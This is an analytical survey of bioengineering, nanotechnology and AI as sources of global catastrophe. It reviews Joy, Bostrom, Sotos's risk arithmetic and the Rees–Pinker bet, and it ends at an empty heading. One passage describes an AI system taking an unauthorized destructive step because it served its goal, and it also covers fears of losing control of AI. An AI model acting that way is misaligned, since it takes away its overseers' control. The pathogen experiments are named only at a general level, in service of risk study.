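# Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI as shared catastrophic risks: small groups, protection against other catastrophes, and joint regulation

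## The three technologies and what counts as a global catastrophe

Writers on global catastrophe have treated bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) as a group since about 2000 because the three have similar risks and benefits. A few people with the right knowledge might use any of them to do worldwide harm, which once took a government. Any of them might also help to prevent other disasters, such as pandemics or extreme climate change. Knowledge or technology that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called *dual use*. Some writers conclude that one set of international rules should govern all three fields, while others think the fields are not similar enough to share a treaty.

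### The technologies

Bioengineering is the engineering of living organisms. Its older form, genetic engineering, joins DNA from one organism to DNA from another and has produced insulin, a hepatitis B vaccine and pest-resistant crops. Synthetic biology goes further. Wilson's 2013 legal study of all three fields, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, describes two approaches: assembling catalogued stretches of DNA in new combinations, and writing DNA from scratch. As of late 2026, bioengineered drugs, vaccines and crops are ordinary products, and laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers.

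Artificial intelligence is the science and engineering of intelligent machines. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the Oxford philosophers Beckstead and Ord (2014) distinguish narrow systems, such as a chess program, from general systems, which could think and plan across all the domains that humans can. General systems existed only in very primitive forms when they wrote, but in late 2026 general-purpose AI systems are in everyday use, and the most capable carry out programming and research tasks that would take a skilled person hours. Some of the older fears concern a more advanced system, a *superintelligence* that would far surpass human minds and improve its own design.

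Nanotechnology covers materials and devices between one and a hundred nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 100,000 of them across. The word covers products and proposals that have little in common beyond their size, and most confusion about the danger starts there. Wilson sorts them into four generations:

- Nanomaterials are ordinary substances reduced to the nanoscale, where they become stronger, lighter or more conductive. More than 800 products contained them when Wilson wrote, among them sunscreen, tennis rackets and stain-resistant trousers.
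- Active nanostructures change their behaviour in response to their surroundings. Researchers had tested one in rabbits, as a way of carrying a drug to inflamed brain cells.
- Nanosystems would have thousands of interacting parts, like a very small machine.
- Molecular nanosystems would include *molecular manufacturing*, in which programmable machines build products molecule by molecule.

Nanomaterials may be toxic, because such small particles may enter lungs, blood vessels and cells in ways that the same substance in bulk does not. The worry about molecular manufacturing is that it could produce new weapons, or machines that copy themselves out of control. As of late 2026, nanomaterials are sold around the world, but nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system.

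### How large a disaster has to be

There is no agreed line between a large disaster and a global catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, eds., 2008), from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, uses its title loosely for risks that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region escapes, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not. Bostrom and Ćirković leave the range between these two examples vague and say that they see no need yet for an exact cut-off.

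Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, also give a much higher threshold, which they credit to Atkinson: the death of more than a quarter of humanity. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means more than two billion deaths, at least 200 times the top of Bostrom and Cirkovic's range. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars meet the lower threshold but not Atkinson's.

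Someone who warns that a dozen people could cause a global catastrophe may mean an outbreak like that of 1918 or an event that would leave no country intact, and good evidence that they could cause the first may not be evidence that they could cause the second. Writers do not always say which they mean. Wilson adopts the lower threshold, while *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, refers to hundreds of millions or billions of deaths.

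*Existential risk* is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom and Cirkovic grade any risk by its scope (from one person to all future generations), its intensity (from imperceptible, such as losing one hair, to terminal) and its probability. An existential catastrophe ranks highest in both scope and intensity. A worldwide tyranny that never ended might count, even without mass death.

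Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, so nobody can manage the risk by trial and error. After an ordinary catastrophe, however terrible, survivors can rebuild and take precautions against the next one. The loss also extends to people not yet born. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that a stable population lasting another ten million years would total about 500 trillion people. Anyone who gives those lives weight will see a far larger difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone than someone who doesn't.

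Beckstead and Ord use a calculation to argue that such risks are more likely to come from technology than from nature. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in any given century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is less than 2 percent. Since humans are still here, the natural risk is probably lower than that. A known weakness of this inference is that only a species that had survived could make the calculation. Even so, humanity has no comparable record of surviving engineered diseases or advanced AI, and its record with the nuclear bomb, the one older technology that could kill most of humanity, is not reassuring. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

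### Four routes to harm

Of the routes to catastrophe, deliberate misuse gets the most attention. A *rogue actor* is a person, group or state that would use a technology for mass harm in defiance of law. A *small group*, in this debate, is anything from one person to a few dozen people acting without a state's backing. The two terms are easily confused. A government that released an engineered disease would be a rogue actor but not a small group, while a university laboratory is often a small group with good intentions.

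Those good intentions do not rule out accidents. According to Beckstead and Ord, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus of mice, in 2001 and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 percent, even in mice that were immune to the original. Wilson, citing a press report, gives a rate of 100 percent, which Beckstead and Ord attribute to a different team's work two years later. Known diseases have also escaped from laboratories. Baum and Wilson mention several SARS infections from laboratories in 2003 and an apparent release of foot-and-mouth disease through a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007.

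None of these accidents came close to a global catastrophe, but experiments on H5N1 bird flu persuaded Baum and Wilson that an accident could cause one. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread easily between ferrets. The altered virus never escaped. Baum and Wilson point out that the natural strain had killed 60 percent of people with reported infections, and they argue that the release of an airborne version could meet the usual definition of a global catastrophe. As Wilson notes elsewhere, many infections go unreported, so the true death rate is lower. The ferret experiments also don't establish how the virus would spread among people.

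Unlike the products of the other two fields, an AI system can choose how to pursue a goal, so it might take a destructive step that nobody authorized because that step helped it finish its task. An engineered virus can spread against its makers' wishes, but it doesn't make such choices. In 2014 the evidence for this danger from AI was mostly opinion, and opinion was divided. Beckstead and Ord report a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers in which the median respondent gave an 8 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity from machines able to do most human jobs. Only 29 of the 100 replied. A panel of about 20 leading researchers that met in 2009 was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord concluded only that nobody could rule the risk out.

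War between states is the remaining route to catastrophe. The Soviet Union tried to engineer a highly virulent, antibiotic-resistant form of anthrax. The Future of Humanity Institute feared that advanced AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and that a country with molecular manufacturing could mass-produce new weapons and set off an arms race. A race would also make accidents more likely, because a government that fears falling behind is less willing to wait for safety tests.

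A single event may involve more than one route, as when a thief steals a virus from a legitimate laboratory, but it still matters which route a writer has in mind. Bostrom and Cirkovic put their chapters on biotechnology and nanotechnology under "hostile acts" and their chapter on AI under "unintended consequences". That division was always rough, because biotechnology can also cause harm through laboratory accidents, and it leaves little room for deliberate misuse of AI.

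### How the three came to be grouped

In *Engines of creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) expected progress in AI and molecular engineering to yield tiny mechanisms controlled by microscopic computers. He imagined an "assembler" that could build copies of itself and coined "grey goo" for what might follow if such a machine escaped control.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped bioengineering with nanotechnology and AI in an essay for the magazine *Wired*. The essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), discussed "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics", and by robotics he meant intelligent machines. Joy grouped the three because they could produce organisms or robots that copy themselves and multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He added that these technologies would put mass destruction within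 reach of individuals and small groups.

The British astronomer Martin Rees discussed the theme in *Our Final Century?* (2003). Wilson says Rees put the chance of human extinction before the twenty-second century at fifty percent, but Wilson took the number from a magazine's review of the book, so it deserves little weight. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume, Rees asked how a connected society could guard against both "error" and "terror" by empowered individuals.

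That volume covered the three technologies alongside asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and climate change. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave three practical reasons for covering them together. Different disasters can cause damage through the same mechanisms, such as social collapse. Attention and money are scarce, so someone has to compare the risks. A precaution against one danger can also increase another, which a specialist in the first may never notice.

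In 2013, Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, narrowed the list to the three technologies and proposed a treaty for them. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic or existential risk, through accidental release or bioterrorism. He saw conflict between ordinary people and people with inheritable genetic alterations as a future risk, along with the risks from AI and advanced nanotechnology. He thought AI was "nowhere near" the level needed to pose such a risk, and advanced nanotechnology then existed only in computer models.

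Wilson also says that nanomaterials, already in hundreds of products, might turn out harmful enough to count as a global catastrophic risk, though not an existential one. It is hard to see why his ranking places that possibility wholly in the future. His judgement of AI is more dated, because his examples of progress, a car that had driven itself 140,000 miles and computers that had won at chess and at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

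The list of technologies in this group has also never been quite fixed. A year after Wilson, the Future of Humanity Institute named four: synthetic biology, AI, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the Earth's climate) and distributed manufacturing, with nanotechnology as an extreme case of the last. Beckstead and Ord gave full sections only to engineered pathogens and AI. The drafters of a treaty on "emerging technologies" therefore have to decide early which technologies it covers and why.

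There are three disputes in this literature. The first is whether a catastrophe is more likely to come from small groups, which might not need a state's resources if they have cheap and powerful tools, or from the governments, companies and large laboratories that have most of the skill and money. The second is whether the protection these technologies offer against other catastrophes justifies the risk of developing them. The third is whether one regime should regulate all three technologies, or whether a virus, a computer program and a machine that nobody has yet built need separate rules.

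## Whether small groups or large institutions are the main danger

Some writers fear small groups because they think building a weapon of mass death will soon no longer require a government's resources. Their critics reply that dangerous work still takes skilled teams as well as equipment, and that the large institutions with those teams remain the most likely source of a catastrophe.

### The case for fearing small groups

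Joy made two arguments in his 2000 essay, one of them about materials. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale work. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

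Joy's other argument was about self-replication. An attacker needs roughly ten bombs to destroy ten cities, but one who releases something that copies itself may need to succeed only once. He had spent much of the previous 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He expected runaway copying in the physical world to do far more damage.

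Joy's fear depends both on small groups being able to make a weapon and on the weapon being able to spread by itself. If anyone could make a poison that didn't spread, there might be many murders, but each attack would stay local. If only a national laboratory could make a contagious germ, the whole world would be at risk, but inspectors would have only a few buildings to watch.

Joy had in mind Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy also recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by making a contagious disease. Joy wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski had studied mathematics. Kaczynski's case shows that a trained scientist can spend years trying to kill strangers, but it doesn't show that a biologist with the same wishes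 would have killed millions, which is the point in dispute.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom asks what would have happened if we had already discovered an easy way to make a weapon of mass destruction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

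In that world Szilard can't keep the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. If the government bans nuclear physics, physicists wonder why, and some work it out. If it confiscates batteries and glass, people hide some. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious to destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance. In his pessimistic version, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

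Bostrom calls a world *vulnerable* if some level of technology would almost certainly devastate it under present conditions. Those conditions are that police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, that no institution can reliably solve global problems, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (now more than 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

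A weapon can meet this definition even if it is harder to make than Szilard's imaginary one. The more people a single use would kill, the harder the weapon can be to make and still leave the world vulnerable. Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field that could produce a discovery that makes such a weapon possible.

The thought experiment shows that the world's safety from homemade nuclear bombs depends on a fact of physics that nobody chose. It can't show that biology contains an equally deadly shortcut. Bostrom regards that question as open, though he thinks nobody should be confident that the answer is no. Besides the danger from small groups, he worries about military inventions that would reward whichever state struck first.

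### How risk grows with the number of people

Simple arithmetic explains why access matters so much in this argument. Suppose that n people could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not is 1 − p. If the people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

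1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table sets p at one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| People with access | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The risk rises from one row of the table to the next only because more people have access. While the total risk is small, it is close to n times p, so ten times as many people means about ten times the risk.

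Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this formula to model how long a civilization can last. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of life on other planets that can send messages. In his model, the first use of a civilization-ending technology always succeeds, so the chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(ny) and the median survival time is about 0.7/(np) years.

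To estimate how many people might one day have access, Sotos searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for articles on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found 585,004, by about 1.56 million named authors, of whom almost 180,000 had written five or more. If all 180,000 had the means to end civilization and p were one in a million, the median survival time would be about four years. It would be about 39 years if p were one in ten million and almost 390 years if p were one in a hundred million. Sotos concludes that civilization may have only decades to centuries left, even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology.

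Sotos also imagines hospitals in which a million employees routinely engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. Keeping the risk of catastrophe to 1 percent over ten years would require each employee's annual chance of causing one to be below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". If the number of people with access grew by 1 percent a year, a median time to catastrophe of 600 years would shrink to fewer than 200.

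Sotos says that these calculations concern a technique nobody has invented, and that far fewer people were engineering artificial organisms than were writing papers on genetics. He counts only people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it widely enough to end civilization. He estimated that about two people currently met that test, the leaders of the United States and Russia. This is the only figure in his paper that describes the world as it was, and it supports the concern about large institutions.

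### Wanting, trying and succeeding

For a deliberate attack, p is the product of three quantities that can vary separately: the share of people with access who want to cause mass death, the chance that such a person makes a serious attempt in a given year, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If these are one in 10,000, one in ten and one in ten, p is one in a million.

With 100,000 people, those invented figures mean that ten people want a catastrophe, one of them tries each year, and one attempt succeeds each decade on average. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, someone would still try every year, but the yearly risk would fall from 9.5 percent to 0.1 percent. Accidents need a separate estimate, because the people who cause them don't want them to happen. Sotos includes every cause in his p, from hatred to incompetence.

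The formula also assumes that people act independently. But one attacker may inspire others, several people may act on the same ideology, and a single vaccine may block many separate plans. Counting individuals is also misleading if an attack requires a team, since twenty people who have to cooperate are one potential attacker.

The reason p is uncertain also matters. Sotos says that any spread around the average value of p makes survival less likely, so his estimates are a best case. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but the effect is small. If one person among the 100,000 had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the others had no chance, the average would still be one in a million, and the yearly risk would rise only from 9.5 to 10 percent. The practical difference would be large, because the police would have to find one person instead of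 watching 100,000.

Uncertainty that applies to everyone at once has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no workable method exists, so that p is zero for everybody, and a 10 percent chance that one does and p is one in 100,000. The average is again one in a million. But the yearly risk is 6.3 percent, and the risk over a century is 10 percent instead of almost 100 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the danger never exists. This kind of shared uncertainty seems closer to what is known about engineered pandemics, and it makes Sotos's long-run forecasts look too pessimistic.

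The value of p will not stay constant either, since better tools may raise the chance of success and better vaccines may lower it. Sotos leaves out near misses, although a failed attack that killed thousands would surely change how governments treated all laboratories. He doubts that defence can keep up. Unless people are vaccinated in advance, somebody has to detect the outbreak, identify the germ, develop a remedy and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold.

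No small group is known to have caused a global catastrophe in the 26 years since Joy's essay. The chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 7 percent if the yearly risk had been 9.5 percent, and about 77 percent if it had been 1 percent. The record so far is therefore good evidence against the highest estimates, near 10 percent a year, but almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would still be alarming.

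### Whether knowledge is enough

Joy assumed that someone with the right information could use it. Sociologists and historians of weapons programmes have attacked that assumption more effectively than any other part of the small-group argument. They emphasize *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues rather than from written instructions. A cook who has only read about bread will probably ruin the first loaves, and laboratory work has many more steps that can go wrong.

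In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She finds that money, equipment and scientific documents did not guarantee results. Teams needed years of work together, managers who let them share what they learned, and enough stability to keep experienced people. Secrecy made all of this harder, because it separated scientists who needed one another's advice. Secrecy is especially damaging for a small group, which has to hide from the police and so can't ask outsiders why an experiment has failed.

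Kathleen Vogel reaches a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators took this as proof that anyone with the sequence could do the same. Vogel studied how the work was done and found that it depended on craft skills that the laboratory had built up over many years and that the published paper did not pass on.

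Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris extended the criticism to synthetic biology as a whole in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). Engineers in the field hoped to make biology as predictable as assembling standard parts, and security experts often wrote as if the engineers had already succeeded. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris reply that engineering biology remained difficult even for professionals. They also object to treating cheap DNA as a cheap weapon, since an attacker who had the DNA would still have most of the work to do.

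If these writers are right, tacit knowledge lowers two numbers in the formula, because fewer people have real access than have read the literature, and fewer attempts succeed. Either change could reduce the risk a hundredfold.

People who fear small groups have several answers, one of which is that some people do have the scarce skills required. By Sotos's count, almost 180,000 people had written five or more articles on genetic techniques, and many of them presumably had the hands-on experience that an amateur lacks. The need for tacit knowledge is a strong argument against the fear that anyone with an internet connection could start a pandemic, but a much weaker one against the fear that a trained specialist, such as Joy's embittered molecular biologist, could do so.

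The kind of weapon also matters. The old state programmes spent much of their effort producing agents in bulk and preparing them for delivery. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so an attacker needs enough of it to reach every victim. A contagious disease would spread from person to person, so an attacker would need to produce and deliver less of it. Sotos thinks this would make delivery easier but still difficult, which seems fair. The history of anthrax programmes may therefore make a pandemic seem harder to cause than it is, although easier delivery doesn't make a pandemic germ any easier to design.

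The strongest answer is that skills can become unnecessary. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Vogel and Jefferson's team all published before general-purpose AI systems could advise someone in a laboratory, and experiments on uplift would have to test whether such systems now supply the missing skill. Falling prices are weaker evidence. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), co-written with Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, Rees notes that the first draft of the human genome came from a project with a $3 billion budget, and that sequencing a genome now costs less than $1,000. But sequencing is reading DNA, and being able to read a genome cheaply does not teach a person to design a new one that works.

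### Whether anyone wants to

Pinker's main objection is that very few people are eager for senseless destruction, and fewer still have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". He adds that lone geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats, and that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to ruin complicated plots.

Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to kill as many people as possible. Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors are about one in 45,000 people. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is about 0.18, so the chance that even one such person exists is roughly one in six.

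However, the wish to cause a catastrophe and the skill to do it may well be related. Years of training and steady work with colleagues might weed out people who hate humanity, which would make the danger even smaller. But Sotos raises the possibility that someone who already wants a catastrophe might study biology to cause one, and a single determined student of that kind would make the population average meaningless.

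In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would press a button that destroyed the world, and describes several types of people. Some religious believers think the world has to end before it can be saved. Some radical environmentalists want to free the planet of humans. A person who cares only about reducing suffering might conclude that the surest way is to end all life. Others have private grievances that fit no ideology, like those of many school shooters.

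The typology shows that a sane or organized person could want such a thing, but not how many such people there are. Most of them have no scientific training. Torres distinguishes between wanting to kill many people and wanting to kill everyone, which is useful because most terrorists want something that they or their followers would have to be alive to enjoy.

Rees agrees with Pinker about most terrorists. He thinks governments, and terrorist groups with specific aims, will always hesitate to release a contagious disease because they can't predict where it will spread. He fears a "deranged loner with biotech expertise" who doesn't care who dies. This concession helps his opponents more than he seems to notice, because the organizations with the most skilled people have the least reason to start a pandemic, and the loner lacks the colleagues whose help Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found so important.

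Rees replies that even one successful attack would be too many. He compares the risk to financial markets, where a sudden loss can wipe out many years of steady gains. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe make a similar point about human variety in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. They argue that however foolish or immoral an action is, some fraction of people would choose it. This is surely true of a weapon that needs only a battery and a piece of glass to make, but less clearly true of a project that takes years, during which the attacker has many chances to fail, give up or get caught.

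Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. If the danger comes from a handful of people who could be talked out of their beliefs, this would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. But it would not prevent accidents, and a person with no group and no known ideology is hard to deradicalize because nobody knows to approach him.

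### The case against large institutions

So far the critics have argued that small groups are less dangerous than they look. The claim that large institutions are more dangerous needs separate evidence.

One reason to see large institutions as the main danger is that they have already built weapons capable of mass killing. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, far more than any terrorist group could recruit. Bostrom notes that the world's nuclear arsenals reached 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War, that nine states now have nuclear weapons, and that no group outside government is believed ever to have had one. Nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, as Sotos points out, so knowledge alone has not been enough for such groups to acquire one.

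Laboratory accidents provide more evidence. Escapes of SARS and foot-and-mouth disease stayed small, but Sotos mentions a worldwide influenza pandemic in the late 1970s that came from a virus preserved in a laboratory. Its descendants circulated for about thirty years. How the virus reached the public remains uncertain. The usual explanations are a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong, and in either case the people responsible would have been professionals doing authorized work. Rees and Pinker say that many hundreds of laboratories now study or modify dangerous germs, so even a very low accident rate at each could add up to many accidents.

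Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, takes the argument furthest. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that a few powerful states and companies create most of the risk of global catastrophe. They own the nuclear arsenals, produce the fossil fuels and are racing to build advanced AI. He says competition pushes them to accept dangers the public would refuse, and that their leaders are often unusually hungry for power. He thinks the focus on lone madmen distracts attention from these well-known organizations.

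The formula fits Kemp's view as well as Joy's. Nine governments that each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would produce a yearly risk of about 0.9 percent, the same as 9,000 people who each had a one in a million chance. Many potential attackers create a high risk only if their average p isn't correspondingly small, and Joy, Rees and Sotos offer little evidence about that average.

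Defenders of the small-group view can reply that large institutions have reasons for restraint. A government has a population and territory to lose, and its enemies know where to retaliate, whereas an apocalyptic loner may have nothing that anyone can threaten. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This argument is a good reason to think a government is less likely than a fanatic to cause a catastrophe deliberately, but it barely applies to accidents or to a war that starts through miscalculation.

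They can also reply that Kemp is describing the present. Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels are dangerous in the hands of large organizations because they require mines, factories and armies. Joy claimed that the next technologies would not require these, so where the danger lies today can't refute him. But he can't expect a prediction to outweigh arsenals that already exist. He also thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was likely within about twenty years, and it did not happen in that time.

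Both sides could also be right, because they may be describing different stages of the same event. Joy observed that companies were doing almost all of the work on the new technologies. If a dangerous method comes within reach of thousands of people, a large laboratory or company will probably have discovered it, and commercial suppliers will have made it cheap. Kemp would blame the organizations that created the method, while Joy would worry about the person who used it.

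The categories also overlap when an individual draws on an institution's resources. The two people who Sotos says can end civilization each command a state's weapons. A scientist who steals a germ from an army laboratory acts alone but has relied on the laboratory for materials and training. The risk from such a person depends more on the laboratory's security than on the number of biologists in the world.

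The best response depends heavily on which side is right. Bostrom thinks the world would need global surveillance to survive if weapons of mass destruction became easy to make, and this would give the largest institutions much more power. If Kemp is right that those institutions are the main danger, surveillance would make that danger worse.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that one episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. He reasoned, as quoted in Ridley's *Wuhan wager* (2024), that thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster by then. He was thinking of terrorist groups, "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses, and people who made honest mistakes. Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017 for $400, with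 the winnings to go to charity.

Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied similar viruses. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence, and in their joint article that June they warned that the bet might never be settled.

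In 2022 they agreed on a test. According to Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) confirms that they took the test from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus, 2020), closed on 1 January 2025 with the answer "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

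Neither man thought this settled where the virus came from. Shortly before the deadline, Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who was about to win the bet, put the chance of a leak at 0.6 and thought he had probably deserved to lose. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked, complained that most of the agencies on the list had taken no position and that one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed.

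Later statements conflict. In January 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin most likely, but with low confidence (Klepper 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). Its view would not have counted even before the deadline, because the CIA is not a public health agency. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization finished an assessment that had taken almost three and a half years. In a summary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center republished as *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members say that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

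Even if Rees had won his bet, it would have been poor evidence for the small-group view. The bet covered both terror and error, and a leak from Wuhan would have been an error by trained scientists at a large state institute. Nobody in the dispute over the bet claimed that a lone attacker or a terrorist group had released the virus.

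## Whether to accept the risk in order to prevent other catastrophes

Joy wanted researchers to give up the kinds of knowledge that could lead to self-copying weapons, a remedy he called "relinquishment". His critics reply that the same knowledge protects people from epidemics, attacks and natural disasters, and that giving it up could cause more deaths than it prevents.

### The danger of giving up

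Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, takes Joy's fears seriously but rejects his remedy. Hughes argues that governments have never managed to ban a dangerous technology that also had valuable peaceful uses, and he expects bans on bioengineering, nanotechnology or AI to fail too. The campaign to renounce nuclear weapons after the Second World War failed, for example, and in 1957 the United Nations settled for an agency that oversees nuclear power.

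A country that kept its promise would also be vulnerable to countries that broke theirs. After the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes. Hughes thinks the United States could still respond to a biological attack because its medical research had grown so strong. A complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would have held back vaccines and detectors for those diseases.

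New diseases, asteroids and earthquakes will threaten people whether or not researchers develop these technologies. Hughes writes that over several decades "technological renunciation may be more existentially risky than technological progress". He also wants strict international regulation of any technology that goes ahead. His argument is a good reason to compare the two risks, but he doesn't compare them himself or offer any probabilities.

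Baum and Wilson's rough test for bioengineering is to encourage a technology if it lowers the total risk of global catastrophe and discourage it if it raises that risk. The test is hard to apply to cases like the ferret experiments with bird flu, which the researchers defended as preparation for a similar strain that might evolve naturally. Adding up the risks can also mislead. Baum and Wilson care most about disasters from which civilization would never recover, so they wouldn't accept a small new risk of extinction just to remove a larger risk of an ordinary pandemic. Like Hughes, they warn that a ban might leave rogue actors with a monopoly.

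These are strong arguments against giving up whole fields, but much weaker arguments against narrow bans. For example, a government can forbid an experiment that makes a virus more contagious and still pay for vaccines.

### The great downside dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, asks whether his readers would play Russian roulette for a million dollars. He guesses that most would refuse, but that someone poor and chronically ill might reasonably accept. The *great downside dilemma* is the same choice for a civilization, which can either forgo a very beneficial technology or risk catastrophe by using it. The right answer depends on how bad life would be without the technology. Baum concludes that reducing poverty and pollution would make reckless gambles less likely, because fewer people would feel desperate enough to take them.

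Civilization faced this choice before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Hughes repeats a story that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would rather have lost the war to the Nazis than accept a risk of three in a million. Hughes says the team had proved by the time of the test that ignition was impossible. Baum is less sure they were confident, and quotes a report from 1946, the year after the test, in which the physicists called further work "highly desirable".

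Compton's limit looks far too strict or far too lax, depending on whether future people count. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. If the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's estimate count equally, the expected loss was 1.5 billion lives.

Baum's other precedent is the radio message that astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent in 1974 towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. If anyone there is hostile, people on Earth won't find out for about 50,000 years. The physicists knew within seconds that the atmosphere had not caught fire, but nobody can yet say whether the Arecibo message was safe, and our survival so far is poor evidence that the risk was worth taking.

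Baum also imagines an AI system with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. If only survival mattered, and if success would remove every other danger, launching the system would be the better choice. But the example allows only two options, launching now or never launching. If ten more years of safety research could cut the system's risk from 50 percent to 20 percent, waiting would almost certainly be better than either.

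Baum thinks some technologies avoid the dilemma because they bring large benefits without adding much risk of catastrophe. His examples are sustainable design (anything from bicycles to advanced solar power), nuclear fusion and space colonization. He supports more spending on fusion but considers space colonization too expensive for now, since refuges on Earth would protect people more cheaply.

This class may be smaller than he suggests. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

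### Risks that come once and risks that recur

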